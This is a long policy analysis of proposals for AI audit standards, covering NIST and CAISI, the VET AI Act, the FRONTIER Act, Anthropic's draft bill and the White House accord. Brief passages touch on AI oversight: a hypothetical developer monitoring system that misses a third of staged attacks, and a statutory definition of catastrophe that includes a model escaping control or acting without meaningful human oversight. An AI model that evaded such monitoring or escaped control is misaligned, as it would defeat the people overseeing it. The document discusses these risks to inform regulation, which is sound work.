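The EAC had too few commissioners to adopt new guidelines from late 2010 until early 2015. It adopted version 2.0, a thorough revision, in February 2021, but didn't certify a machine under it until 2025. In the meantime, states kept buying machines tested against older guidelines. Dividing the work between NIST and another agency keeps NIST, a measurement body, out of political decisions, but the system can stall if the other agency can't act.

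### Whether AI meets the same conditions

Testers in these fields could do their work because the requirements stayed fixed for years, each requirement had a published test procedure, and a law or a buyer required the test results.

The fixed requirements for AI mainly cover records and procedures. An auditor can check whether a company carried out an internal audit, as ISO/IEC 42001 requires, much as a CMMC assessor checks a login policy. Few comparable requirements exist for behaviour. Multi-factor authentication is much the same at a shipyard and a software company, but what counts as a dangerous answer differs greatly between a pharmacy's chatbot and a bank's. New abilities also create new risks, so a requirement written for the chatbots of 2023 would probably not have covered agents that break into other companies' computers. A standard for one narrow use, such as advice on doses, should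 be easier to agree on than one for AI in general.

Published procedures exist for some kinds of AI testing, such as face recognition and benchmarks, but not for testing a whole product whose answers experts must judge. A voting laboratory can run the same marked ballots through a scanner every year. With an AI standard, the procedure would have to be public but the questions secret, because developers could train their models on any published questions.

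Demand is the condition that AI comes closest to meeting. New York's hiring law and the EU's Digital Services Act already require audits, and legislators have proposed more such requirements. CMMC shows that a large buyer can also create demand through its contracts. However, defence contractors had 110 written requirements and a procedure for checking them before the US Department of Defense tried to make outside audits compulsory, whereas New York required audits before there was a settled method for doing them.

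CMMC's suspension also suggests that audit requirements need enough competent assessors at prices companies can afford. This is harder to achieve in AI auditing, because AI developers are trying to hire the same specialists. Legislators could reduce the problem by starting with a small number of high-risk systems instead of every company that uses a chatbot.

### Setting standards early or late

People who want NIST to wait can point to its own advice on passwords. In the early 2000s it recommended complicated passwords that users changed regularly. Many organisations made this a rule, and auditors checked it. But people responded with predictable changes, such as replacing "Summer1!" with "Summer2!", and NIST dropped the advice in 2017. Bill Burr, who wrote the original guidance, said he regretted much of it. Some organisations still enforce the old rule, because rules are hard to remove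 once they are in contracts and checklists. An early AI standard could likewise require auditors to run a benchmark long after models had learned its answers.

People who want standards sooner can point to New York, where auditors had to improvise. Until a public body publishes a standard, each auditor invents her own rules, and firms that sell certificates may establish theirs. Companies then spend money meeting incompatible requirements, which gives them a reason to resist a common standard when it arrives.

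Both risks are real, but they don't apply equally to every part of an audit. The case for waiting is strong for particular tests and pass marks, because something like a list of the most effective attacks on chatbots might be out of date in five months. It is weak for definitions and reporting rules. A rule that a report must name the version tested and list the evidence the company withheld will probably still make sense in five years.

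Publishing a method as a draft reduces the risk of standardising a poor one, because auditors can try it before anyone has to follow it. NIST could learn a lot by having two teams apply the same draft to one chatbot and seeing where their conclusions differ. But drafts can also go unfinished for a long time. NIST's draft on benchmarks still has no final version, so a buyer can cite only a provisional text in a contract.

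Numbered versions let NIST correct a standard without confusing people about which rules applied to an earlier audit. FIPS 140-3 replaced FIPS 140-2 in 2019, but modules validated under the old version stayed active until 21 September 2026, which gave vendors and agencies seven years to adjust. NIST also keeps the lists of approved encryption methods in separate documents, so it can remove a weak method without rewriting the standard. An AI standard could similarly require tests against a list of attacks that NIST updates every few months.

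A new version of a standard helps only if laws and contracts adopt it. NIST published Revision 3 of SP 800-171 in May 2024. The US defence department's usual contract clause required whichever revision was current when it invited bids, so the department issued an exception to keep contractors on Revision 2. The exception was still in force in summer 2026, while a proposed rule for civilian contracts used Revision 3, according to Secureframe. A company with both defence and civilian contracts might have to satisfy both revisions. But if a contract always follows the latest revision, NIST can change a company's legal duties without the company or the legislature agreeing. A contract could instead name one version and switch to the next after a fixed period, such as a year.

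Expiry dates force people to re-examine standards and certificates. FIPS 140 certificates last five years and CMMC certificates three, but either would be far too long for a chatbot whose underlying model changes every few months. Shorter periods require more assessors. For 1,000 products, assessors would have to handle 200 renewals a year if certificates lasted five years, and 1,000 if they lasted one. The workload would be smaller if assessors could check most updates with a quick repeat of the main tests and save full audits for larger changes.

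## Proposals to give AI audit standards legal force

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law requiring outside audits of AI developers, but its members had drafted several. The drafts differ mainly in who would decide what counts as a good audit. The *VET Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a Senate bill, would have NIST write voluntary guidelines. Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito first introduced it in 2024 and reintroduced it in July 2025 as S. 2615. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a House discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan produced in June 2026, would let private auditors propose their own methods, and the director of the government's AI centre would license them.

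In July, Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, a stand-alone bill drawn from the June draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Unless enacted, all these bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. President Trump opposed federal legislation as of late September and instead secured a voluntary accord with the leading companies (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

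The table has two columns for the FRONTIER Act because the bill treats large and very large developers differently.

| Question | VET AI Act | June draft | FRONTIER Act, large developers | FRONTIER Act, very large developers | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criteria? | NIST, in voluntary guidelines | Auditors propose methods, and the AI centre's director approves them | The developer, above a federal minimum | Auditors propose methods, and a new Under Secretary approves them | Each company |
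| Who approves auditors? | Nobody | The AI centre's director | Nobody | The Under Secretary | Nobody |
| How often are audits due? | As NIST recommends | Every six months | Every year | At least every six months | Unclear |
| Who sees the report? | The company decides, with NIST's advice | The centre, and state attorneys general who ask for it | The Under Secretary, and the public with redactions | The Under Secretary, and the public with redactions | A committee of the company's board |
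| What follows a bad one? | Nothing compulsory | Possible fines, and referral to the Attorney General | Possible fines | A written response, possible fines and, in an emergency, an order suspending the model | Nothing compulsory |

### Voluntary guidelines from NIST

Only the VET Act would cover the pharmacy chain, because it applies to companies that use AI systems as well as those that develop them. Under the act, NIST's director would have a year to publish guidelines for internal and external assurance and would review them at least every two years.

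These guidelines would fill several gaps in NIST's existing work. They would recommend how often a company should have an audit, what the audit should cover, and how the company should disclose the results and document its repairs. They would also list the minimum information an auditor should receive. If the pharmacy chain refused to share its logs of real conversations, the auditor could point to that list in her report, though she couldn't force the chain to comply. Under the bill, NIST would identify existing consensus standards on topics such as privacy, dataset quality and harm to individuals, but it wouldn't have to set pass marks.

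The bill defines an external assessor as one that is financially independent of the company, shares no employees with it, and has expertise in data privacy, security and AI risk management. A committee of up to 20 people would recommend more detailed qualifications. Its members would come from at least 12 kinds of organisation, including developers, assessors, labour unions and consumer groups. The Commerce Department would study whether assessors have enough staff and equipment, and whether laboratories that NIST already accredits could do some of the work.

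The bill would give NIST 12 months to write the guidelines, the department another three months to set up the committee, and the committee a further 12 months to report. Even if Congress had passed the bill the day it was reintroduced, the committee's recommendations on qualifications might not have arrived until October 2027.

A company with something to hide could ignore the bill's voluntary guidelines. The bill's stated purposes suggest that assurance builds trust and so helps companies sell AI, which gives a careful company a reason to take part but does little about a careless one. A stronger argument for the bill is that guidelines can become compulsory later, as NIST's security requirements for defence contractors did through their contracts. Unlike New York's hiring law, the bill would also produce a method before anyone had to use it.

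The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee on 31 July 2025.

### Licensing auditors who bring their own methods

Both House texts rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies with a government licence to assess frontier developers. Under the June draft, an applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and measurements and how it would keep them up to date. The director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as CAISSI was then called, could grant a licence only if the applicant was independent of the AI industry and every part of its plan was adequate. The FRONTIER Act keeps this arrangement but gives the licensing power to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

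The advantage is that the government doesn't have to pick one method in a field where methods change every few months. An IVO whose methods became obsolete would lose its licence. But the developer would still choose and pay its IVO, and could prefer one with lenient methods. The Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for assessments, which could rule out the weakest methods. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. These extra assessments resemble the back-checks that helped in Gujarat, but the bill doesn't make them routine or random.

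Under the June draft, an IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, even if the IVO had warned about them. The July bill makes an exception for an IVO that identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. Without that exception, IVOs might refuse to work for the developers that most needed them.

The July bill also removes all mention of NIST and the AI centre. The June draft would have written the centre into law and authorised $100 million a year for three years to fund it. The centre would have developed guidelines with NIST's laboratories and used audit reports to improve them. The July bill authorises no comparable budget for the Under Secretary.

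The July bill largely drops even the word "standards". The June draft required a developer's safety framework to incorporate national and international standards as well as industry practice. The July bill instead requires it to incorporate widely accepted "approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods". NIST's risk framework would probably qualify, but so might a document that developers had written among themselves. The bill leaves room for measurement science in one place. The Secretary of Commerce would have to apply any relevant methods he had published before making the formal finding needed for a final order against a dangerous model. NIST, which is part of his department, could write those methods.

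Anthropic has drafted a bill that would not require evaluators to hold licences. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026, after Anthropic had been circulating it in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Evaluators could start work at once, but the government would have no licence to withdraw if one were careless. Anthropic is also one of the companies the evaluators would examine.

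Like the other bill, the FRONTIER Act does not require a licence to carry out the yearly audits of large developers. The auditor needs only "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models.

### Which developers would need an audit

Both House texts apply only to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The June draft required such a developer to have an IVO if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The FRONTIER Act instead counts revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. It defines a large developer as one with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion, and a very large developer as one with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion.

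Four invented companies, each of which has trained such a model, show what the change does.

| Company | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with few sales | $60 million ($20 million a year) | $1.5 billion | No audit | Yearly audit, no licence needed |
| Mid-sized developer | $3 billion ($1 billion a year) | $8 billion | Licensed audit every six months | Yearly audit, no licence needed |
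| Leading developer | $30 billion ($10 billion a year) | $40 billion | Licensed audit every six months | Yearly audit, plus licensed assessment at least every six months |
| Retailer with one large model | $300 billion ($100 billion a year) | $0.5 billion | Licensed audit every six months | No audit |

The July thresholds are tied more closely to AI work. They cover the start-up, whose model could be as dangerous as anyone's, but not the retailer. The mid-sized developer gets a much lighter audit than before, although $8 billion would pay for a very capable model. The sponsors defend the tiers as a way to concentrate on the few companies that matter most. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes the Republican co-sponsor, Scott Franklin, as saying the bill recognises that "not every AI developer should be regulated the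 same way".

The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If researchers found a way to train a dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, its developer could fall outside the law until Congress amended it.

The July bill also changed the timing of the first assessments. Under the June draft, developers had a year from enactment to hire an IVO, whether or not any IVO had a licence by then. Defence contractors faced a similar problem when the Pentagon required audits before there were enough assessors. Under the July bill, the year starts only when the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO that can take on a client. She must write the licensing rules within 180 days, but she has no deadline for granting a licence. Before she grants one, she must find the applicant's whole plan adequate to ensure acceptable safety. A cautious official could reasonably conclude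 that no plan is adequate, in which case the assessments would never begin. The yearly audits don't depend on licences and would start a year after enactment.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

Each year, an auditor checks whether a developer has "substantially complied" with its own published safety framework. This check has the same weakness as a certificate in AI management, since a company that commits to little can still pass. The FRONTIER Act reduces the problem by requiring the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for the frameworks. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the managers responsible for the framework have real authority.

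The IVO has a harder question to answer. It must judge whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which both House texts define as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. In its simplest form, the test is:

expected benefits > probability of a catastrophe × its cost

Suppose a model brings benefits worth $50 billion a year and could cause a catastrophe costing $500 billion. On this reading, it passes if the yearly probability of the catastrophe is below 10 percent. A model with a 9 percent yearly chance would pass, although it would have a 38 percent chance of causing a catastrophe over five years (1 − 0.91⁵). A more profitable model could pass with an even greater risk. The bill doesn't prescribe this arithmetic, so an IVO could, but doesn't have to, give more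 weight to deaths than to profits. The bill also doesn't specify whether benefits to the developer's shareholders can offset risks to everyone else.

The definition is also too vague to serve as a criterion. One competent IVO could put the probability at 1 percent and another at 15 percent based on the same evidence, and neither could prove the other wrong by testing the model.

The bill uses "catastrophic" only for a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped someone make a weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. If a chatbot told thousands of parents the wrong dose, one at a time, the harm would fall outside the definition. A pharmacy chain could therefore build its chatbot on a model with an excellent IVO report and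 learn nothing from the report about whether the model gives correct ibuprofen doses.

### Who would see the report

Under the June draft, the IVO would send its report to the AI centre, which would publish only aggregate findings from many audits. The FRONTIER Act requires the developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. For the largest developers, the Under Secretary receives the IVO's report at the same time as the developer, so the developer cannot soften it first. Both texts exempt the government's copies from public records requests.

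The developer decides what to redact, and must describe and justify each redaction. The permitted grounds include trade secrets, national security and the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms", which the July bill added. This last category could cover much of what outsiders most need to know. For example, if an IVO staged attacks and found that the developer's monitoring missed a third of them, the developer might redact that figure on the ground that it would help attackers. The developer might be right, but it would also have an interest in hiding a poor result.

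The Under Secretary, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general can ask for a review of a redaction in an IVO report, and the Under Secretary must rule within 30 days. This is close to the independent referee that Casper and colleagues proposed for disputes over access. Journalists and researchers cannot ask for a review, and the bill provides no review of redactions in the yearly audits.

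Both House texts would give auditors far more access than most evaluators have today. An IVO could demand any unredacted records and access to staff and systems that it reasonably needed, and it would have to report any serious limits on what it saw. A developer that refused could be fined up to $1 million a day.

### What would follow a bad assessment

After a critical IVO report, the FRONTIER Act gives the developer 14 days to tell the IVO how it will respond. The IVO then has seven days to say whether those plans are adequate. By day 30 the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary of the findings together with the IVO's opinion.

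The bill doesn't explicitly require the developer to make the repairs the IVO recommends. The Under Secretary could write rules on when repairs are required, and a developer that broke its own safety framework could be fined. Outside those cases, a company could reply to the recommendations, accept a negative opinion and keep selling the model. Publicity would put some pressure on the company, as it did on the face analysis companies after *Gender Shades*.

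If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary may suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company. He can issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement. The developer can demand a hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, though he can renew it on new evidence. Violations carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and a person who deliberately violates an order could go to prison for up to ten years. Under the June draft, the IVO would only have referred the case to the Attorney General and to participating states.

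Anthropic's draft would instead require the government to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it. This protects a developer from an official who wants to punish it for political reasons, but a dangerous model could stay in use during the court case. The FRONTIER Act lets the government act first and mostly keeps the courts out until there is a final order. In return, the orders expire, and no other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the same grounds by another route. Because an AI agent can break into other systems quickly, letting the government act first seems the better rule for a true emergency, provided the hearing is fair.

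The bill also protects IVOs from lawsuits, perhaps too much. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could recover nothing from the IVO, even if the IVO had lied about the model. The bill forbids IVOs to mislead knowingly, but its fines for misleading reports apply only to developers, so the main penalty for an IVO would be losing its licence. The best argument for this immunity is that a single claim could bankrupt any audit firm, so every firm might refuse the work without protection. A cap on damages would address much of that concern while keeping IVOs financially liable.

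### Overriding state laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the statutes this clause targets. California's law, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and describe how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't require an audit.

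The clause may not have the effect described in the summary. A court might read "new" obligations as those a state adds after the federal law takes effect, which would leave the three existing laws unaffected. Developers and states would probably litigate over the meaning of "new".

Ripon Advance reported that the sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state rules. That concern is reasonable, because an auditor who had to apply three definitions of acceptable risk would spend much of her time on paperwork. However, the clause has no delayed start, while the first federal audits would be due a year after enactment and the IVO assessments later. If courts applied the clause to existing laws, developers would have no state or federal audit duties for at least a year.

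The June draft would have overridden more state law than the July bill, but only for three years unless Congress renewed it. It covered any state law specifically regulating the development of AI models. The July bill has no expiry date. It lets states regulate how companies use AI, so New York City could keep its hiring law, and a state could still require pharmacies to audit their chatbots. State attorneys general could also sue developers for breaking the federal rules.

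Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. The company said the wording on this was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

### The White House accord

The accord is the only one of these federal measures already in effect. Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed it on 29 September 2026, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. In the accord, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", the companies promised "robust internal controls" and an "independent external auditor" to assess whether those controls work. They also agreed that a committee of each company's board would evaluate internal and external auditors' reports.

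An auditor working under the accord would therefore check controls the company had chosen for itself. Suppose a developer's only control on its internal AI agents was a weekly review of a few transcripts. An auditor could truthfully report that staff carried out every review, and the board might never learn that the reviews were far too few to catch a rare break-in. A good auditor would object to the control's design, but the accord, as reported, sets no minimum she could cite.

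The accord has no enforcement mechanism either. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it, along with a committee of about ten people. He also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). The companies have a motive to expose their rivals' failures, but they can't do that without seeing one another's audit reports, and they all benefit if outside checks stay light.

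Duball reported that Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had already answered such doubts by calling the accord "a start". The accord states that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. Trump defended self-policing by saying that the models are so complex that outsiders find it very hard to examine them. If he is right, the external auditors he asked the companies to hire will have the same difficulty.

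A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, which might include a developer that advertised an independent audit it never had. Duball noted that Trump omitted the commission from his list of agencies that would deal with bad actors.

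## Whether NIST should lead, and who else could

Auditors hired under the White House accord have no agreed method to follow, and those licensed under the FRONTIER Act would each use their own. The case for having NIST write a shared method rests on four premises: it knows how to measure, companies will show it things they would hide from a body that could fine them, it drafts in public, and it already takes part in international standards work. As of late 2026, some of these premises are stronger than others.

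### Measurement skill

NIST's skill at measurement is the easiest premise to defend. Its face recognition tests and the statistical methods in AI 800-3 show it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, reports that CAISI, NIST's AI centre, is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. It names Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, as the centre's head of AI safety.

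Measurement is only part of an audit. An auditor also has to judge whether a release procedure worked throughout a six-month period, decide what to write when a company withholds records, and notice when she has grown too close to a client. NIST has some experience with procedures, since it wrote the instructions for assessing defence contractors' security, but accountants have far more practice at staying independent and writing audit opinions.

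NIST could also lose its specialists. In February 2026, the House Science Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to the agency about a rumoured policy on foreign researchers. They said the policy would severely damage NIST's ability to do cutting-edge research. The letter is weak evidence that anyone has left, because it was based on rumours and NIST had not responded to them.

### Cooperation with an agency that can't fine anyone

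Developers voluntarily give CAISI sensitive material. On 5 May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Digital Policy Alert, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, 2026). Government evaluators may test the companies' models before and after release, including in classified settings, and the developers may supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, announced in August 2024, and it renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

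No law required the companies to do this, which supports the premise. But METR can't punish companies either, and Anthropic has given it desks and access to internal tools. CAISI's particular advantage is that it can test models in classified settings with experts from other agencies. This matters for questions about weapons, but hardly at all for a pharmacy chatbot.

A more serious weakness in the premise is that NIST, which can't punish a developer itself, belongs to a department that can. On 12 June 2026 another part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) says the bureau apparently acted on another company's tip about a loophole in the models' restrictions. Transformer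 reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model only days earlier, though its tests had little influence on the decision. Nothing suggests that Anthropic suffered for cooperating with the testers, but a cautious lawyer at any developer would notice that the testers and the enforcers report to the same secretary.

### Public drafts and a secret framework

NIST usually publishes a draft and lets anyone comment. For example, it took comments on its guide to customised AI tests until 6 October, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Its publications are also free, whereas ISO sells its standards. Public comment doesn't guarantee a good or balanced result. Most patients' groups can't pay staff to write long comments, as large developers can. NIST also once approved a random number generator that probably contained a deliberate weakness.

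Agencies other than NIST lead the government's framework for testing frontier models. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge. They were to create classified tests of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before other partners receive it. The order rules out compulsory licensing. NIST's director is only one of several officials the three agencies had to consult.

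A White House official told Semafor that the framework was finished by the 1 August deadline, but the White House wouldn't say whether it would publish the framework. On 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations, from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, asked the president to release it. They accepted that parts might have to stay secret, but argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could put smaller laboratories at a disadvantage and help big developers capture the process. An unpublished framework also can't serve as a public audit standard, because auditors can't apply criteria they aren't allowed to read, and their readers can't check that the criteria were applied.

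### Influence abroad

NIST's committee work and its influence on the International Network's guidance give the agency more reach than the voluntary status of its own guidance suggests. But its stated aims may make other countries wary. A slide that NIST (2026) showed its advisers in March lists the goal of positioning the United States "to dominate in the AI technical standards arena". Longterm Wiki's copy of the AI centre's web page lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments among the centre's tasks.

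A European committee could reasonably ask whether a NIST proposal is the best method or just the one that suits American developers. It would have more reason to worry about a definition of acceptable risk than about a formula for sample sizes, which it can check for itself.

### CAISSI's money and leadership

Most of the case against NIST concerns CAISI. ABC News reports that the centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. Transformer also counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund, which brings this year's total to about $15 million, and it puts the British institute's funding at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. The innovation think tank IFP estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year for its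 "AI readiness" tasks under the US government's AI Action Plan.

At $250,000 a person, $10 million would employ 40 people and leave nothing for computing. That might be enough to write good audit methods, but it is not enough to also test every leading American model before release, assess Chinese ones and advise other agencies. By Brundage and colleagues' rough estimate, $10 million would buy only 17 to 33 audits of frontier developers at the lowest level of assurance.

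The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. Representative Khanna (2026) wrote to the Commerce Department that public reporting indicated the White House had ousted Fall too, but the department confirmed only that he resigned. The centre still had no permanent director in November.

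An auditing standard takes years to write and then needs maintenance. Raman can keep CAISI running, but he also has to manage the rest of NIST, and developers may hesitate to invest in a method that the next director could drop.

### Which reports have stopped

In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the new executive order. The Wall Street Journal first reported this, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. Officials were growing more worried at the time that advanced models could help people launch cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Some officials thought the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda.

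The centre still publishes some of its work, although news reports often say it has stopped altogether. On 8 July it issued CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which found this Chinese model similar in overall ability to an American model released about six months earlier. NIST also lists later assessments of two other Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, as well as advice on handling incidents during AI training and testing. Outsiders can still read about the weaknesses of some foreign models, but not about CAISI's tests of the American models that most US companies use. Khanna cites reporting that the assessments of Chinese models no longer cover propaganda and censorship, which the AI Action Plan had asked the centre to examine.

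Security is a good reason to withhold a working attack or a finding that would help someone make a pathogen, but it doesn't explain why the centre can't publish which version it tested, how it tested it, and whether the developer fixed the problems it found. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, supported the NSA's role but also asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible", because open findings help other researchers (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

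Without those reports, it is hard to judge the centre's work. Transformer found that recent documents from OpenAI and Anthropic listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none by CAISI. The British testers may be better, but CAISI may also have reported some faults only in classified form, and the developers decide what to include. The arrangements weren't fully open before the pause either. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI made no provision for public transparency about testing.

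### Closer to the White House

In October Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Cairncross was among the officials who told the centre to stop publishing its reviews. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that people at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News.

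Critics fear that officials could change or bury findings to please the technology industry. The government's explanation, as a White House official told The Information, is that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decision-makers. This explanation has some merit, because when the government restricted Anthropic's models in June, the people who had tested them had little say, and the outcome depended largely on a contest among senior officials and business leaders. Some people think that closer ties to the president could also bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

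Britain offers some support for that view. Its institute has no direct regulatory powers, but its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer thinks the institute has more influence across government than CAISSI. So being close to political leaders doesn't have to ruin a testing body. But while an adviser needs the president's attention, a body that writes audit standards needs developers, auditors and foreign governments to believe that no politician chose the result. An informal reporting line is particularly bad for a standards body because outsiders can't tell who gave which instructions.

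### NIST's other laboratories

CAISI is a small part of NIST. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory runs the face recognition tests and has decades of experience in computer security. NIST's work outside the centre has continued in public. For example, it took comments until late September on a draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis*.

Much of what an auditor needs could come from these laboratories. They could work out how many paraphrased questions equal one independent question, or organise a comparison between five testing firms, without secret access to a frontier model. But politics can still affect them. NIST's director is also CAISI's acting head, and the White House has already told NIST which topics to remove from its risk framework.

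### Testing developers while writing their rules

Even a well-funded and independent CAISSI would face a conflict between its testing agreements and any role in setting audit criteria. Suppose a developer lets the centre stage attacks inside the company, and its monitoring system misses a third of them. The centre is also drafting a criterion for such monitoring. If the criterion allows at most 10 percent of attacks to get through, the company will fail and may not renew its agreement. A limit of 40 percent would let the company pass but make the criterion nearly worthless. Even honest staff could drift towards the looser limit, because they need access to the company's next model.

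Without the agreement, though, the centre might not know how well monitoring works in practice, and could set a limit that no company can meet. Cooperation helps the centre set better-informed criteria, but also gives it a reason to be lenient.

NIST has largely avoided this problem with face recognition. Developers submit face recognition software voluntarily too, but NIST sets no pass mark, and a vendor that withdrew might lose buyers who rely on the results. A frontier developer would lose much less by ending its agreement with CAISI. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. It may respect the centre's expertise, prefer a tester that can't compel it to do anything, or both.

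It would help to separate the two jobs, with CAISI testing the models and the Information Technology Laboratory drafting criteria in public from pooled results. With only five or six leading developers, though, readers might still guess whose system missed a third of the attacks. A legal duty to provide access would be a more complete solution because testers would no longer depend on developers' goodwill, but developers might then volunteer less than they do now.

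### Bills to put the centre into law

CAISSI exists because the Commerce Department chose to create it, and two bills would give it a firmer basis. The House Science Committee unanimously approved one of them, the AI Security and Innovation Act, on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. The bill would also commission a study of moving the centre out of NIST, either to another Commerce office or to its own agency within the department.

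The other bill, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), has sponsors from both parties and would keep the centre inside NIST. The centre's mission would be to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI, which could feed into the work of standards organisations. Among its many tasks, it would catalogue existing tests and check how well they work, which would be especially useful to auditors. The bill also adds unrelated work, such as listing high-priority occupations for AI training.

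Like the audit bills, both will lapse in early January unless Congress passes them. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, and steadier funding would help it recruit. But the White House could still remove a director or hold back a report unless Congress also protected the director from dismissal and required the centre to publish its reports.

### Other bodies that could lead

International standards bodies have the widest reach. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC, the main regional standards organisations, are writing standards to support the AI Act. Once the European Commission formally accepts a standard, companies that follow it are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. No NIST document has that effect in Europe. But the two bodies missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline. Committees that need broad agreement also tend to settle on procedures instead of limits,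 and nobody has shown that such standards make AI safer. A 2026 NIST report only sketches a possible way to find out whether an AI standard achieves its goals.

Accountancy bodies already have rules on evidence, conflicts of interest and forms of opinion, and can discipline their members. They would be well suited to writing a standard audit report. But they have little basis for deciding how to test a language model, and they would have a conflict of interest because their members would sell the audits.

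Private institutes such as METR work much faster. METR published reviews of Anthropic's August risk report within about two months. But these institutes depend on donors and developers' permission, and they can't oblige anyone to use their methods. Competing IVOs could also innovate quickly, but each would have a reason to favour methods that attract clients. Competition would improve audit methods only if someone neutral compared them, which is the kind of work NIST does well.

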